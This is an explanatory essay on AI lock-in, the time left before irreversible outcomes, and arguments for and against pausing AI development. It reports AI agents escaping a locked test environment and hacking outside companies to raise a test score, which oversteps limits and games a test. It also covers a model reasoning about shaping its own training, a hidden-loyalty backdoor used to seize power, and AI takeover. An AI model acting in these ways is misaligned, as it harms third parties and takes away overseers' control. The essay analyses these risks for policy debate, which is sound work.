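# AI lock-in, the time left to get AI right, and the case for a pause

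## The argument from permanence to time

Artificial intelligence (AI) may cause changes that nobody could later undo. A system that its developers cannot control might end human rule over the world, or a small group might use AI to keep power permanently. People would have to correct their mistakes before such a change, so the time left to do so is worth protecting. Some researchers, campaigners and heads of AI companies want to extend that time by halting or slowing the improvement of the most advanced AI systems. Critics doubt that a halt would work or think it would do more harm than good, though some of them accept the rest of the argument.

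### The terms

*Lock-in* is a state in which some important feature of the world, such as who rules or which values guide AI, is very unlikely to change for a very long time. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) tie it to a moment when notable uncertainty about the feature's long-run outcome gives way to a much smaller set of possibilities with more than a trivial probability. Human extinction is one of their examples. Lock-in need not be bad, and they note that liberal democracy may itself need some of this stability to survive in the long run. They judge the probabilities from the standpoint of an imagined observer who is far better informed than anyone alive and has seen millions of civilisations like ours run their course, so people could pass the moment of lock-in without noticing.

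The *window* is the time between now and the point of lock-in. Suppose that in 2031 a government will hand control of its army to AI systems loyal to one leader, and nobody will be able to remove that leader afterwards. The window for preventing this would close in 2031. The window for another outcome, such as the loss of human control over AI, could be longer or shorter.

*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it would also have to outdo the best chemists at designing medicines, the best diplomats at negotiating, and the best people at almost every other kind of mental work. American sources may use the word more broadly, because President Trump signed an order in September 2026 that makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in general,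 as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Lock-in could come before superintelligence in the strict sense. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman base their case on artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. If a company's models automated its AI research one January, and their successors outperformed top experts in almost every field by December, takeoff would have lasted eleven months. It could be this quick because of what developers call recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which each generation of AI helps to build the next.

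*Misalignment* occurs when an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed a case involving its own AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had wanted to measure their skill and had not intended them to attack anyone.

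A *pause* is a halt to improving the capabilities of the most advanced AI models, either for a fixed time, such as a six-month stop on training larger models, or until a condition is met. *Pacing* is deliberately slowing capability gains without necessarily stopping them. For example, a company that could release a stronger model every two months might release one every four and use the extra time for safety testing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also distinguishes pacing from halting training.

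### Where the argument comes from

The argument builds on the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. This definition depends more on whether humanity could recover than on how cruel the disaster is. Bostrom stresses how horrible a ten-year Nazi-style empire would be, but counts it as an "endurable" risk for humanity as a whole because people could eventually rebuild. The same empire would be an existential risk if it had no prospect of ending.

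Bostrom next argues that if a disaster would be permanent, all the learning has to happen before it. Humanity learned to handle fires, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, as people suffered the harm, saw what had gone wrong and changed their habits. That method fails when a disaster leaves nobody to learn from it, or nobody with the power to act on the lesson. Bostrom's first man-made example is the test of the first atomic bomb, when there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If it had, no second test could have corrected the mistake. It turned out to be physically impossible, so the case also shows that people may fear a permanent outcome that was never going to happen. Bostrom still counts it as a risk because the people deciding had only the knowledge of the time.

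A failure can be permanent even if humanity survives. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) describes one such failure, "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches the height of its technology but in a form that is dismal and beyond repair. Much of the worry about AI is about this kind of failure, in which people would survive but live under rulers or machines they could not replace.

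In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suggested that humanity should first bring existential risk down to a low level, then spend a long period working out what kind of future would be best, and only then make irreversible choices. He called the middle stage the long reflection. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, reads it as a case for holding off on irreversible technological projects, including AGI, and adds that the philosopher William MacAskill suggested it might last perhaps "a million years". Nobody has built the institutions that such a reflection would need, and the idea serves mostly as an ideal to compare shorter delays against.

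The first widely publicised demand for a delay was far more modest. Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter, which has 31,810 signatories by the institute's count, called for a pause that was public, verifiable and included all the key developers. If the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly, it asked governments to impose one. During the six months, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) clarified that the letter did not call for a ban on AI research in general or on products already on the market.

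The pause did not happen. Amodei argued in 2026 that it would have made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone seriously or to act coherently in the world, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of stronger ones. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, issued by the same institute in 2025, replaced the fixed term with conditions. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that this could be done safely and strong public support.

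In 2026, leading AI developers themselves called for pacing. Amodei did so in essays, and the signatories of a July statement, "Pacing the Frontier", included 1,324 employees of such companies, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

### The five premises

Put in order, the case for a pause runs as follows. After each premise stands the later step of the judgement that tests it.

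1. Some AI outcomes would be permanent. *Would an AI outcome be irreversible?*
2. Such outcomes could arrive soon. *How long is the window?*
3. People can correct mistakes only before such an outcome. *Does permanence favour waiting?*
4. More time would improve the outcome. *What can people do in a short window, and how long a delay is worth its cost?*
5. A pause would supply that time. *When should a pause come and in what form, and would it hold against rivals?*

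If all five premises are true, a pause would make the outcome better. The argument needs every one of them, so small doubts add up. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming that the ones before it are. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so a person can find each premise likely and the whole argument unlikely. A pause could still be sensible at those odds, depending largely on what would be lost by delaying. Bostrom compares an unknown risk to a cave that may have a hungry lion in it. Staying out can be sensible if the chance of a lion is one in three, or much lower, provided that little is lost by staying out.

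Each premise also has its own weak point. On permanence, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make very long-lasting institutions *feasible*, but they say they are mostly not estimating how likely anyone is to build one, and a case for action needs that estimate too. They allow that almost nobody might want an institution whose goals its own founders could never change.

The value of a pause depends on how much time is left before lock-in. A one-year pause lengthens a two-year window by 50%, but a forty-year window by only 2.5%. If decades remain, permanence is still a reason to take care and fund research, but the case for stopping anything this year is much weaker.

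Correction must come before lock-in, almost by definition. But waiting may not keep every option open, although the argument usually assumes that it does. Bostrom's permanent failures include a stagnation in which humanity survives but never reaches its technological potential, for instance because a stable world government blocks further change. A pause that nobody could lift would also be a lock-in. This possibility is worth taking seriously, because Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society will impose legal limits that hold back the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date.

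Amodei's complaint about 2023 suggests a general test of whether more time would help, which is whether anybody can say what the extra months are for. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted to use them to write shared safety rules, but it is less clear whether six months would have been enough to write good ones. Some supporters of a halt have similar doubts. *Stop AI now*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that a pause by the United States alone would last a few months, or a few years with luck, and that nobody can count on solving the problem in that time because nobody yet knows everything that needs solving. If that is right, a pause could start on time and still not change the outcome.

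### Three claims that people run together

People who debate a pause in public often conflate three claims: that time matters, that it matters more than anything else, and that a pause is the way to gain more of it.

The claim that time matters is the easiest to defend. It requires only that some extra preparation before lock-in would make a good result more likely, and people on opposite sides of the pause debate accept it. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if used well. But Amodei (2026) still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

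Anyone who claims that time matters more than anything else has to weigh it against what a delay gives up, including medical treatments that would otherwise arrive sooner. The usual support for the claim is an estimate of how many people could live in the future. Bostrom supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at once. If each person lives about a hundred years, that makes 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10⁻⁸, would then be worth 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million. On these numbers, almost any reduction in the risk outweighs almost any ordinary benefit.

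Bostrom's calculation explicitly assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whether or not the person exists yet. Someone who gives little weight to people not yet born gets a far smaller figure. Even if both assumptions are granted, safety takes priority over gaining time. Bostrom's rule of thumb, which he calls maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Under this rule, delay is valuable only so far as it raises that probability, and a delay that lowered it would be a mistake.

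A pause is one of several ways to get more useful safety work done before lock-in, which is what matters in the end. The total depends on how much time is left and how much work researchers finish each year. If three years remain and researchers complete one unit of work a year, they will finish three units. A one-year pause would raise the total to four if work continued at the same rate, or to three and a half if it ran at half speed during the pause because the remaining questions could be studied only on stronger models. Without a pause, adding a third more researchers would also raise the total to four, provided the newcomers were as productive as the rest.

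## Testing whether an AI outcome would be irreversible

No government has ever been permanent. Anyone who claims that an AI outcome would be permanent has to explain why the things that ended earlier governments would stop happening. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss four causes: foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological or social change that favours new values, and internal revolt. Military defeat ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. In the Soviet Union and communist China, according to the economist Bryan Caplan, ideology changed mostly because one leader succeeded another. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. Many other regimes fell because their own soldiers rebelled or didn't stop others from rebelling.

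They argue that AGI could remove all four causes. To last, an institution would have to preserve a detailed record of its values, act on them faithfully, and prevent disruption.

### Why AGI could make an institution last

Writing preserves values badly because nobody can ask long-dead writers, such as those of the Bible, what they would have thought about a moral question raised by a new technology. An institution with AGI could instead store a whole mind, either a working digital copy of a human brain or an AI system that had discussed difficult cases at length with the institution's founders. Centuries later, officials could start up the stored mind and ask for its judgement. The founders' values would then stay in power after their deaths. Removing death as a source of change may matter less than it seems, because an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicates that the average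 dictator would rule for only four more years if ageing disappeared.

An institution can keep copying errors from building up by storing several copies of a file and taking the majority reading for each binary digit. An error then survives only when most of the copies share it. If each copy of a digit has an independent 1% chance of damage in a year, the chance that the majority of three copies is wrong is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. With five copies, it is about 0.001%. The independence assumption fails if one fire or meteor destroys all the copies, so the institution would also have to spread them around the world. After that, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could erase the record.

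Even a perfect record is useless if the people meant to follow it have other plans. Rulers today depend on soldiers and officials who have their own desires, which is one reason coups succeed. AGI systems could do those jobs instead. Because designers could give these systems a single goal, test them in many simulated crises and perhaps read their reasoning directly, a government with an army of them would not have to fear mutiny.

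Nobody yet knows how to build AGI that reliably pursues the goals its makers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that an institution seeking permanence would face a relatively easy version of this problem. Its AI systems would need to be only about as capable as humans, and they could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban faster rivals. Their values would only have to be close enough to the founders' own. For example, a system built to prevent the use of weapons of mass destruction could misjudge some borderline cases and still stop every flagrant one. If even this proved too hard, the future would probably still not stay open, because they expect that misaligned AI systems would end up ruling the world.

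The last step, preventing disruption, assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power, for instance because most of the world's powers agreed to create it. No foreign state would be strong enough to invade. New technologies would still appear, but they would be unlikely to help a powerless group overtake an institution with such a large head start.

Natural disasters would be a small threat. Ord estimates the existential risk from them at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of surviving a million years (10,000 centuries) would be 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. An institution run by AI could have much better odds, because asteroids and supervolcanoes endanger civilisation mainly by filling the sky with dust, and machines can run on nuclear power or stored energy until it clears.

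The institution would still have human opponents. In the extreme case, it could assign a loyal AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting computing power that probably matched or exceeded a human brain's cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person around the clock for a year would have cost $87,600, far too much to do for everybody. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. If that continued, the yearly cost per person would fall to between $14,600 and $292 after ten years. Much lighter surveillance would probably be enough, because the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or escaping into space.

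Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman find the arguments about preserving values and preventing disruption solid, but are less certain about faithful execution. They are most confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by halting all progress. They think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, unless an alien civilisation interfered.

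These arguments show only that such an institution is feasible. They leave open whether it is likely or desirable, and whether anyone could build one as soon as AGI arrives. On likelihood, the paper argues only that if each year brings some fixed chance of entering a stable state, society will eventually enter one. This is no reason to expect lock-in soon, since a chance of 0.1% a year takes a thousand years to add up to 63%.

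### What could cause lock-in this century

William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) gives reasons to expect lock-in sooner. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. MacAskill looks for events that could easily go differently, would have effects lasting a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and would predictably change how good the future is. He expects AGI to speed up technological progress so much that several such events could follow one another within years or decades.

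An AI outcome could become irreversible if AGI enforced a society's institutions. A dominant state could train an AGI to understand the state's constitution, give it authority over the police and the army, and store copies of it in many places. Officials could restart the original to check whether later versions had stayed loyal. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's AI systems were built to do.

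Power could also become concentrated. If AI improves itself very quickly, a small lead could grow into a decisive one, and the winner would no longer face the competition that forces governments to change. A world dictator could still step down or reconsider, but MacAskill thinks this is unlikely, partly because a dictator never has to listen to opposing arguments.

Rulers might also stop dying. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate it closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that ended ageing would have a similar effect and give rulers a selfish reason to secure their position for much longer.

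The people they ruled could change as well. Most future beings will probably be AI systems, whose makers will be able to choose their preferences. A dictator who could design a contented population would not need to spy on it. Free societies could also get stuck if each generation gave its successors its own moral views, because moral progress may depend on new people who see things differently. Adults could even fix their own views in place. For example, a religious zealot might alter his brain so that no evidence could shake his faith.

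Space settlement is the strangest of these mechanisms, but MacAskill thinks it could become possible surprisingly soon after AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Sending small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies would probably take only as much energy as the Sun emits in minutes or hours. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely.

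Lock-in can happen in stages. Suppose the leaders of a world government are very likely to hold power for 10 years, and use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". After ten such stages, they would have ruled for 10 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 10,230 years. The argument works only if the risk of losing power falls over time. If the risk stayed at 10% per stage, their chance of surviving all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and it would keep falling towards zero with further stages. If the risk halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they would have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

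An outcome could therefore become irreversible before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. Early choices about AI may also last longer than their makers intend. OpenAI, for instance, writes its guidelines for model behaviour to apply no more than three months ahead, but Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that such choices will strongly influence later, more powerful models.

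In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the longer essay, MacAskill writes that he is "not very confident" that the events he describes will occur. His best guess is that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century, which would leave most of it in place. He expects most of the fall to come from causes other than extinction or AI takeover. The estimate is consistent with a one-in-three chance that everything becomes fixed and a two-in-three chance that nothing does, but also with a modest narrowing that is certain to happen. He doesn't give a calculation for it.

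### Which outcomes are hardest to undo

An outcome is reversible if somebody is left who could undo it and would want to. By this test, extinction is the hardest outcome to reverse and economic dependence on AI is the easiest.

*Extinction* leaves no humans to undo anything. If most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. He also gives around a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe if no civilisation from Earth did. If these were independent even chances, the region would stay empty in one case in four. Humans would be gone in every case, so these guesses affect how much would be lost more than whether the loss could be reversed.

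*AI takeover* could leave survivors who badly wanted to reverse it, but they would have to defeat systems that had already beaten them when humans still controlled the armies and factories. The AI systems might later change their goals or treat people well, but that would no longer be up to humans.

Under *permanent rule by a few*, humans still make the decision, but very few of them do. The LessWrong essay *Here Are The Pathways* describes one way this could start. Someone with access to the training of a widely used AI system gives it a hidden loyalty that affects its behaviour only in certain situations, so the system passes the usual tests. Once critical infrastructure depends on the system, that person uses it to seize power, then uses AI surveillance to make organised dissent nearly impossible. Auditors could stop this before the system is released, but once the surveillance is in place,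 the ruler might be the only person able to end their rule.

*Frozen values* are harder to rank, because people might be fully able to change course but never want to. Ord defines lock-in by whether key features of civilisation are almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid that definition because it is hard to say what a being "can" do when its makers designed it to dislike the change. A good argument might still persuade voters who are able to doubt their values, but if they have all removed that ability from their own minds, the result could be as permanent as any dictatorship.

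People might also get stuck on false beliefs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models a group of N agents, some human and some AI, who learn from one another. The group becomes stuck when (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, where λ₁ and λ₂ are how much the humans and the AI systems trust each other. With 101 agents, this happens when the two trust levels multiply to more than 0.01, for example when both are above 0.1. Beliefs moved towards the truth in 15 simulations with (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ at 0.9, but every group settled on something false in 15 more with it at 1.1. The simulations don't show whether any real society has crossed the threshold.

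*Economic dependence on AI* is the most reversible outcome. Kim, Lee and colleagues call this weaker condition "AI Lock-In" in *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). People rely on AI so heavily that they lose their own skills and cannot cope when the systems fail or an enemy cuts them off. Suppose a country stopped training radiologists because AI read all its scans. It could train new ones, but that would take years, and patients would suffer in the meantime. Such dependence is hard to undo, but it isn't lock-in as defined earlier. Kim and colleagues warn, however, that it could become irreversible if nobody deals with it in time.

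### Drifting goals, rivals and gradual loss of control

Critics of the technical case often start by questioning whether an AI's goals would stay stable. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, so new experiences can shift them, and the same may turn out to be true of AGI. Error correction would not prevent this, because it protects against faulty copying, and a mind can also change through correct reasoning. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson observes that firms, cities and nations can last more or less forever and still change their values greatly, and that software, which can also last indefinitely, "consistently rots".

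Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that an institution could keep resetting its AI systems to a tested state. Before an important decision, it could run many fresh copies of the original system, present the evidence to each in a different order, and compare their verdicts. If some argument kept changing their minds, a very cautious institution could ban that argument, or halt all philosophy and technology.

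These measures should work well against random drift, which changes different copies in different ways, but they work less well against an argument that changes every copy in the same way. The institution would then have to accept the change or refuse to think about the subject. Refusing is also dangerous, since an institution that froze technology too early might not leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

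However, drift would not necessarily give people back control. If an AI-run state slowly changed its goals, its future would be hard to predict, but its citizens might be no better able to remove it. The objection is therefore much stronger against frozen values than against AI takeover, and it does not apply to extinction.

Existing models sometimes reason about their own training. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a report from the safety lab Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (2026) found the model considering, unprompted, how its actions would affect later models. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported similar reasoning in their own models. Such reasoning might help a model protect its goals from training, but a few examples of it give us almost no evidence about whether any goal would last for years, let alone permanently.

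Hanson also doubts that any single power would come to rule the world. Immortal beings can compete with one another. He thinks the takeover scenario depends on one AI system improving itself extremely fast, which he finds unlikely. As long as rivals remain, they will keep forcing one another to change.

MacAskill has several answers to this. A country could lock in its own constitution at home while holding a stable share of world power. Rivals could sign a treaty that AGI enforces, or a lasting advantage for defenders could keep every border where it is. The last has little support in history. He acknowledges that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways around them. A treaty looks more plausible, but it depends on a method of inspecting AI systems that does not exist yet.

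Competition could also cause lock-in. Hanson says that rivals in a stable environment might gradually converge on whichever values best help them win. He guesses that values would converge much faster under a central authority that could regulate competition. An authority set up to prevent a bad lock-in could therefore cause one, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to enforce a long pause. On balance, rivalry makes a single permanent world order less likely, but it doesn't protect against extinction and might make it more likely if the rivals go to war.

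*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could permanently lose control without anyone trying to take or keep it, and without any single event marking the loss. The paper starts from the premise that governments and markets serve people partly because they depend on them. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, so even dictators have to keep enough people willing to cooperate.

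AI could end that need through a series of individually reasonable decisions. A company might replace some of its staff because its competitors have. A government might let AI systems draft its laws because they work faster. Income would then go to the owners of AI instead of workers, and the state would rely on taxes from AI companies, much as some oil-rich states rely on oil and are less responsive to their citizens.

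People might keep growing richer while their share of influence shrank, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until they struggled to meet basic needs. Owning shares might not protect them. England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

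Ordinary checks and balances may fail here too. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would solve the economic problem, but citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed them. The process is hard to reverse because people lose their means of resistance along the way. Strikes have no force when machines do the work, and if machines also replace soldiers, there are no troops who could refuse to fire on a crowd.

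Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues' account leaves out politics. He says it includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that would slow it down, so the society it describes moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real people notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise. He expects the anticipation of powerful AI alone to provoke major social conflict, which could divert or reverse the trend well before the technology matures.

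Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that AI surveillance could let a state stop protests before they began. Jedlička's point is strongest in the early years, when workers can still strike and governments still need their votes and taxes. It weakens as workers lose that influence. A backlash that came early enough could reverse the process, but neither side offers a way to tell how late would be too late. This kind of outcome would become harder to reverse each year, with no clear point at which it became irreversible. The best warning signs would be figures such as the share of economic output that goes to AI systems or the share of major company decisions that they make.

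### A checklist for judging a claimed lock-in

Four questions help separate a permanent outcome from one that is only bad or long-lasting. They can be applied, for example, to the claim that a president who replaces the army and police with loyal AI systems will rule forever.

1. **What is fixed?** The claim covers who rules one country. It leaves open who rules the rest of the world, and perhaps what the president will want in twenty years.
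2. **By what mechanism?** Loyal machines rule out a mutiny and make a revolt very difficult. They do not stop a foreign invasion, and the president will still die unless medicine ends ageing or an AI successor takes over.
3. **Who could undo it?** The president could, and so could a stronger foreign state. The engineers who maintain the machines might also be able to, as long as the machines need them.
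4. **At what cost?** Before the handover, a court ruling or a vote in parliament might be enough. Afterwards it could take a war, and the price would rise further if the president used the first ten years to secure the next twenty.

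## Testing whether permanence favours waiting

Economists have studied irreversible choices since the 1970s, when they asked whether to build on wild land that nobody could restore. Their work supports waiting before an irreversible act, but only under certain conditions. The same reasoning can also count against a pause, because waiting can have permanent effects too.

### Option value

One early case was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner might estimate the average value of the forest and of the road, then choose the larger. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, proved that planners who work this way make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, reached a similar conclusion about developing natural land.

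A city that keeps the forest can still build the road next year, when it may know more about what the forest is worth, but building the road now means losing the forest for good. Comparing averages leaves out this *option value*, which is the extra worth of keeping a choice open until more is known.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines option value exactly. Let K be the future benefit of keeping the land wild and D the future benefit of developing it, both uncertain today. A planner who will learn the facts before choosing can expect E[max(K, D)], where E is the average over all possible cases. A planner who must choose in advance can expect only max(E[K], E[D]). Option value is the first amount minus the second. It is never negative, because a planner who knows the facts can always make the same choice as one who doesn't.

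Option value can still be small. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to other countries. Option value was large in a survey of 158 people about cleaner water at Clear Lake in Iowa. Respondents valued a year to learn more at over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

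### Launching now or waiting

Suppose a government is deciding whether to allow the launch of a superintelligence. The launch has a 70% chance of going well, which is worth +100, and a 30% chance of going permanently wrong, which is worth −100. Never launching is worth 0. Launching now is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 on average, so a government that compared only these two values would launch.

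Now suppose the government could find out which case it was in by waiting, at a loss of 10. The 10 covers everything people lose through the delay, including the lives of those who die before AI can help to cure them. The government would launch in the good case and refuse in the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 − 10 = 60. That is 20 more than launching now is worth, although the odds and the stakes are the same.

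Permanence matters because it makes the loss from a bad launch so large. If the government could undo a bad launch for a net loss of 20, launching now would be worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 64, slightly more than waiting. The two choices are equal when the net loss is about 33. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* makes the point that reversibility is a matter of degree. In this example, economic dependence on AI might cause a net loss below 33, while an AI takeover would cause one far above it.

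The best choice also depends on how likely the government initially thinks the bad case is. With the same stakes and a fully informative wait, waiting is best when that chance is between 10% and 90%. Below 10%, a warning isn't worth waiting for. Above 90%, the government would do better to cancel the launch.

### What the wait has to teach

If the government learns nothing by waiting, it faces the same gamble afterwards and has lost 10 to the delay. Waiting is then worth 40 − 10 = 30, which is less than launching now. The result is the same if the government learns everything but would launch whatever the tests find, for instance because investors have already spent so much. Waiting can therefore be better than launching now only if the government learns something that could change its decision.

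Waiting can be worthwhile even if researchers don't learn everything. Suppose safety researchers use the time to develop a test that catches a share *s* of bad cases and never raises a false alarm. Waiting is then worth 30 + 30*s*, which is more than 40 if the test catches over a third of bad cases.

A test developed on today's models might not work as well on later ones. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical model of AI pacing, safety knowledge keeps a fraction e^(−*d*Δ*F*) of its value when capability rises by Δ*F*. If *d* is ln 2, each one-unit gain in capability halves that value. A test that caught 60% of bad cases today might then catch only 30% after a one-unit gain, and waiting to develop it would be worth 39, compared with 40 for launching now. If knowledge kept its full value and research were equally productive at every stage, doing the research first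 would be best, because early knowledge protects people for longer.

Some knowledge may come only from using the technology. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that society learns about the risks as time passes, and finds that gradual adoption is best. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that harms become visible only when people adopt AI. Society then learns nothing about the harms by waiting, so even a pessimist may want to start adopting it.

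Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 60% chance that it also does damage of 2 in both. Using it for one period loses 0.2 on average. If people can withdraw it as soon as they see damage, they have a 40% chance of gaining 1 in the second period, so the plan is worth −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If they can't withdraw it, they lose 0.4 on average over the two periods. Reversibility therefore strengthens the case for starting early, although Gans finds that a mildly pessimistic planner may want a small rollout even when adoption is permanent.

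Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can survive and study, and not with extinction.

Suppose the government first runs the superintelligence at a tenth of full scale. This trial takes as long as waiting, shows which case holds, and does a tenth of the permanent damage if things go badly. It is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 10 − 10 = 57, compared with 30 for waiting without learning anything.

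Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, develop this idea for a technology that nobody can scale back. They consider a company that gains more than society does if the technology is good, or suffers less if it is bad. A regulator limits how far the company may scale up in each period and revises the limit as evidence comes in. They prove that the right limit of this kind gives society the best guaranteed result, however the company learns and whatever its exact preferences. A company that goes slower than the limit keeps the option of stopping if bad news arrives.

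The argument for a trial depends on damage growing with scale. That is plausible for many uses of AI in business, but much less so for a superintelligence that could escape from a laboratory, because the first trial might do all the damage.

Waiting can also be worthwhile if it makes AI safer, even if the government learns nothing about which case it is in. Suppose safety research cuts the chance of the bad case from 30% to *x* before the government launches. Waiting is then worth 90 − 200*x*, which beats launching now if *x* is below 25%. Many supporters of a pause hope for this kind of progress. To justify the wait, they would need evidence that researchers could cut the risk by more than five percentage points in the time available.

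### Whether the choice stays open

Waiting for better knowledge, even perfect knowledge, doesn't help if someone else makes the decision first. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, repeats a warning from the business literature that a delay counts as an option only if it comes with a credible right to act later, a limit on the losses, and a real decision left to make.

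A rival could remove that decision. Suppose there is a chance *q* that another country launches the same gamble while the government waits. The government would then face the gamble's average value of 40, minus 10 for the delay, leaving 30. Waiting is therefore worth 60 − 30*q*, which is better than launching immediately only if *q* is below two thirds. If the rival were more careless and its launch would go well only 60% of the time, the limit on *q* would fall to 40%. The case for one country waiting by itself therefore depends on how close rivals are and how they would respond.

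Waiting could also close off the choice to launch. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* notes that governments rarely repeal regulations, so option value can be a reason to delay regulating too. The OECD finds a similar conflict in climate policy. A government that acts now may commit money it can't recover, but if it waits, some of the warming may be irreversible. In both cases, each choice is hard to undo, so people can't assume that doing less is the reversible one.

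### A pause that never ends

In an essay on indefinite pauses, Barnett argues that a temporary pause might become permanent. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that later became part of a full phase-out. Other moratoriums did end, such as the one scientists began in 1974 on some genetic engineering experiments and later lifted. But Barnett expects an AI pause to be extended by default if ending it requires proof of safety, because an AI system might hide its intentions and nobody knows how to prove that it isn't.

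Restarting might also become more frightening over time. Computers would keep improving during the pause, so developers could make a sudden leap as soon as it ended. A government that foresaw this might keep extending the pause, and each extension would make the possible leap bigger.

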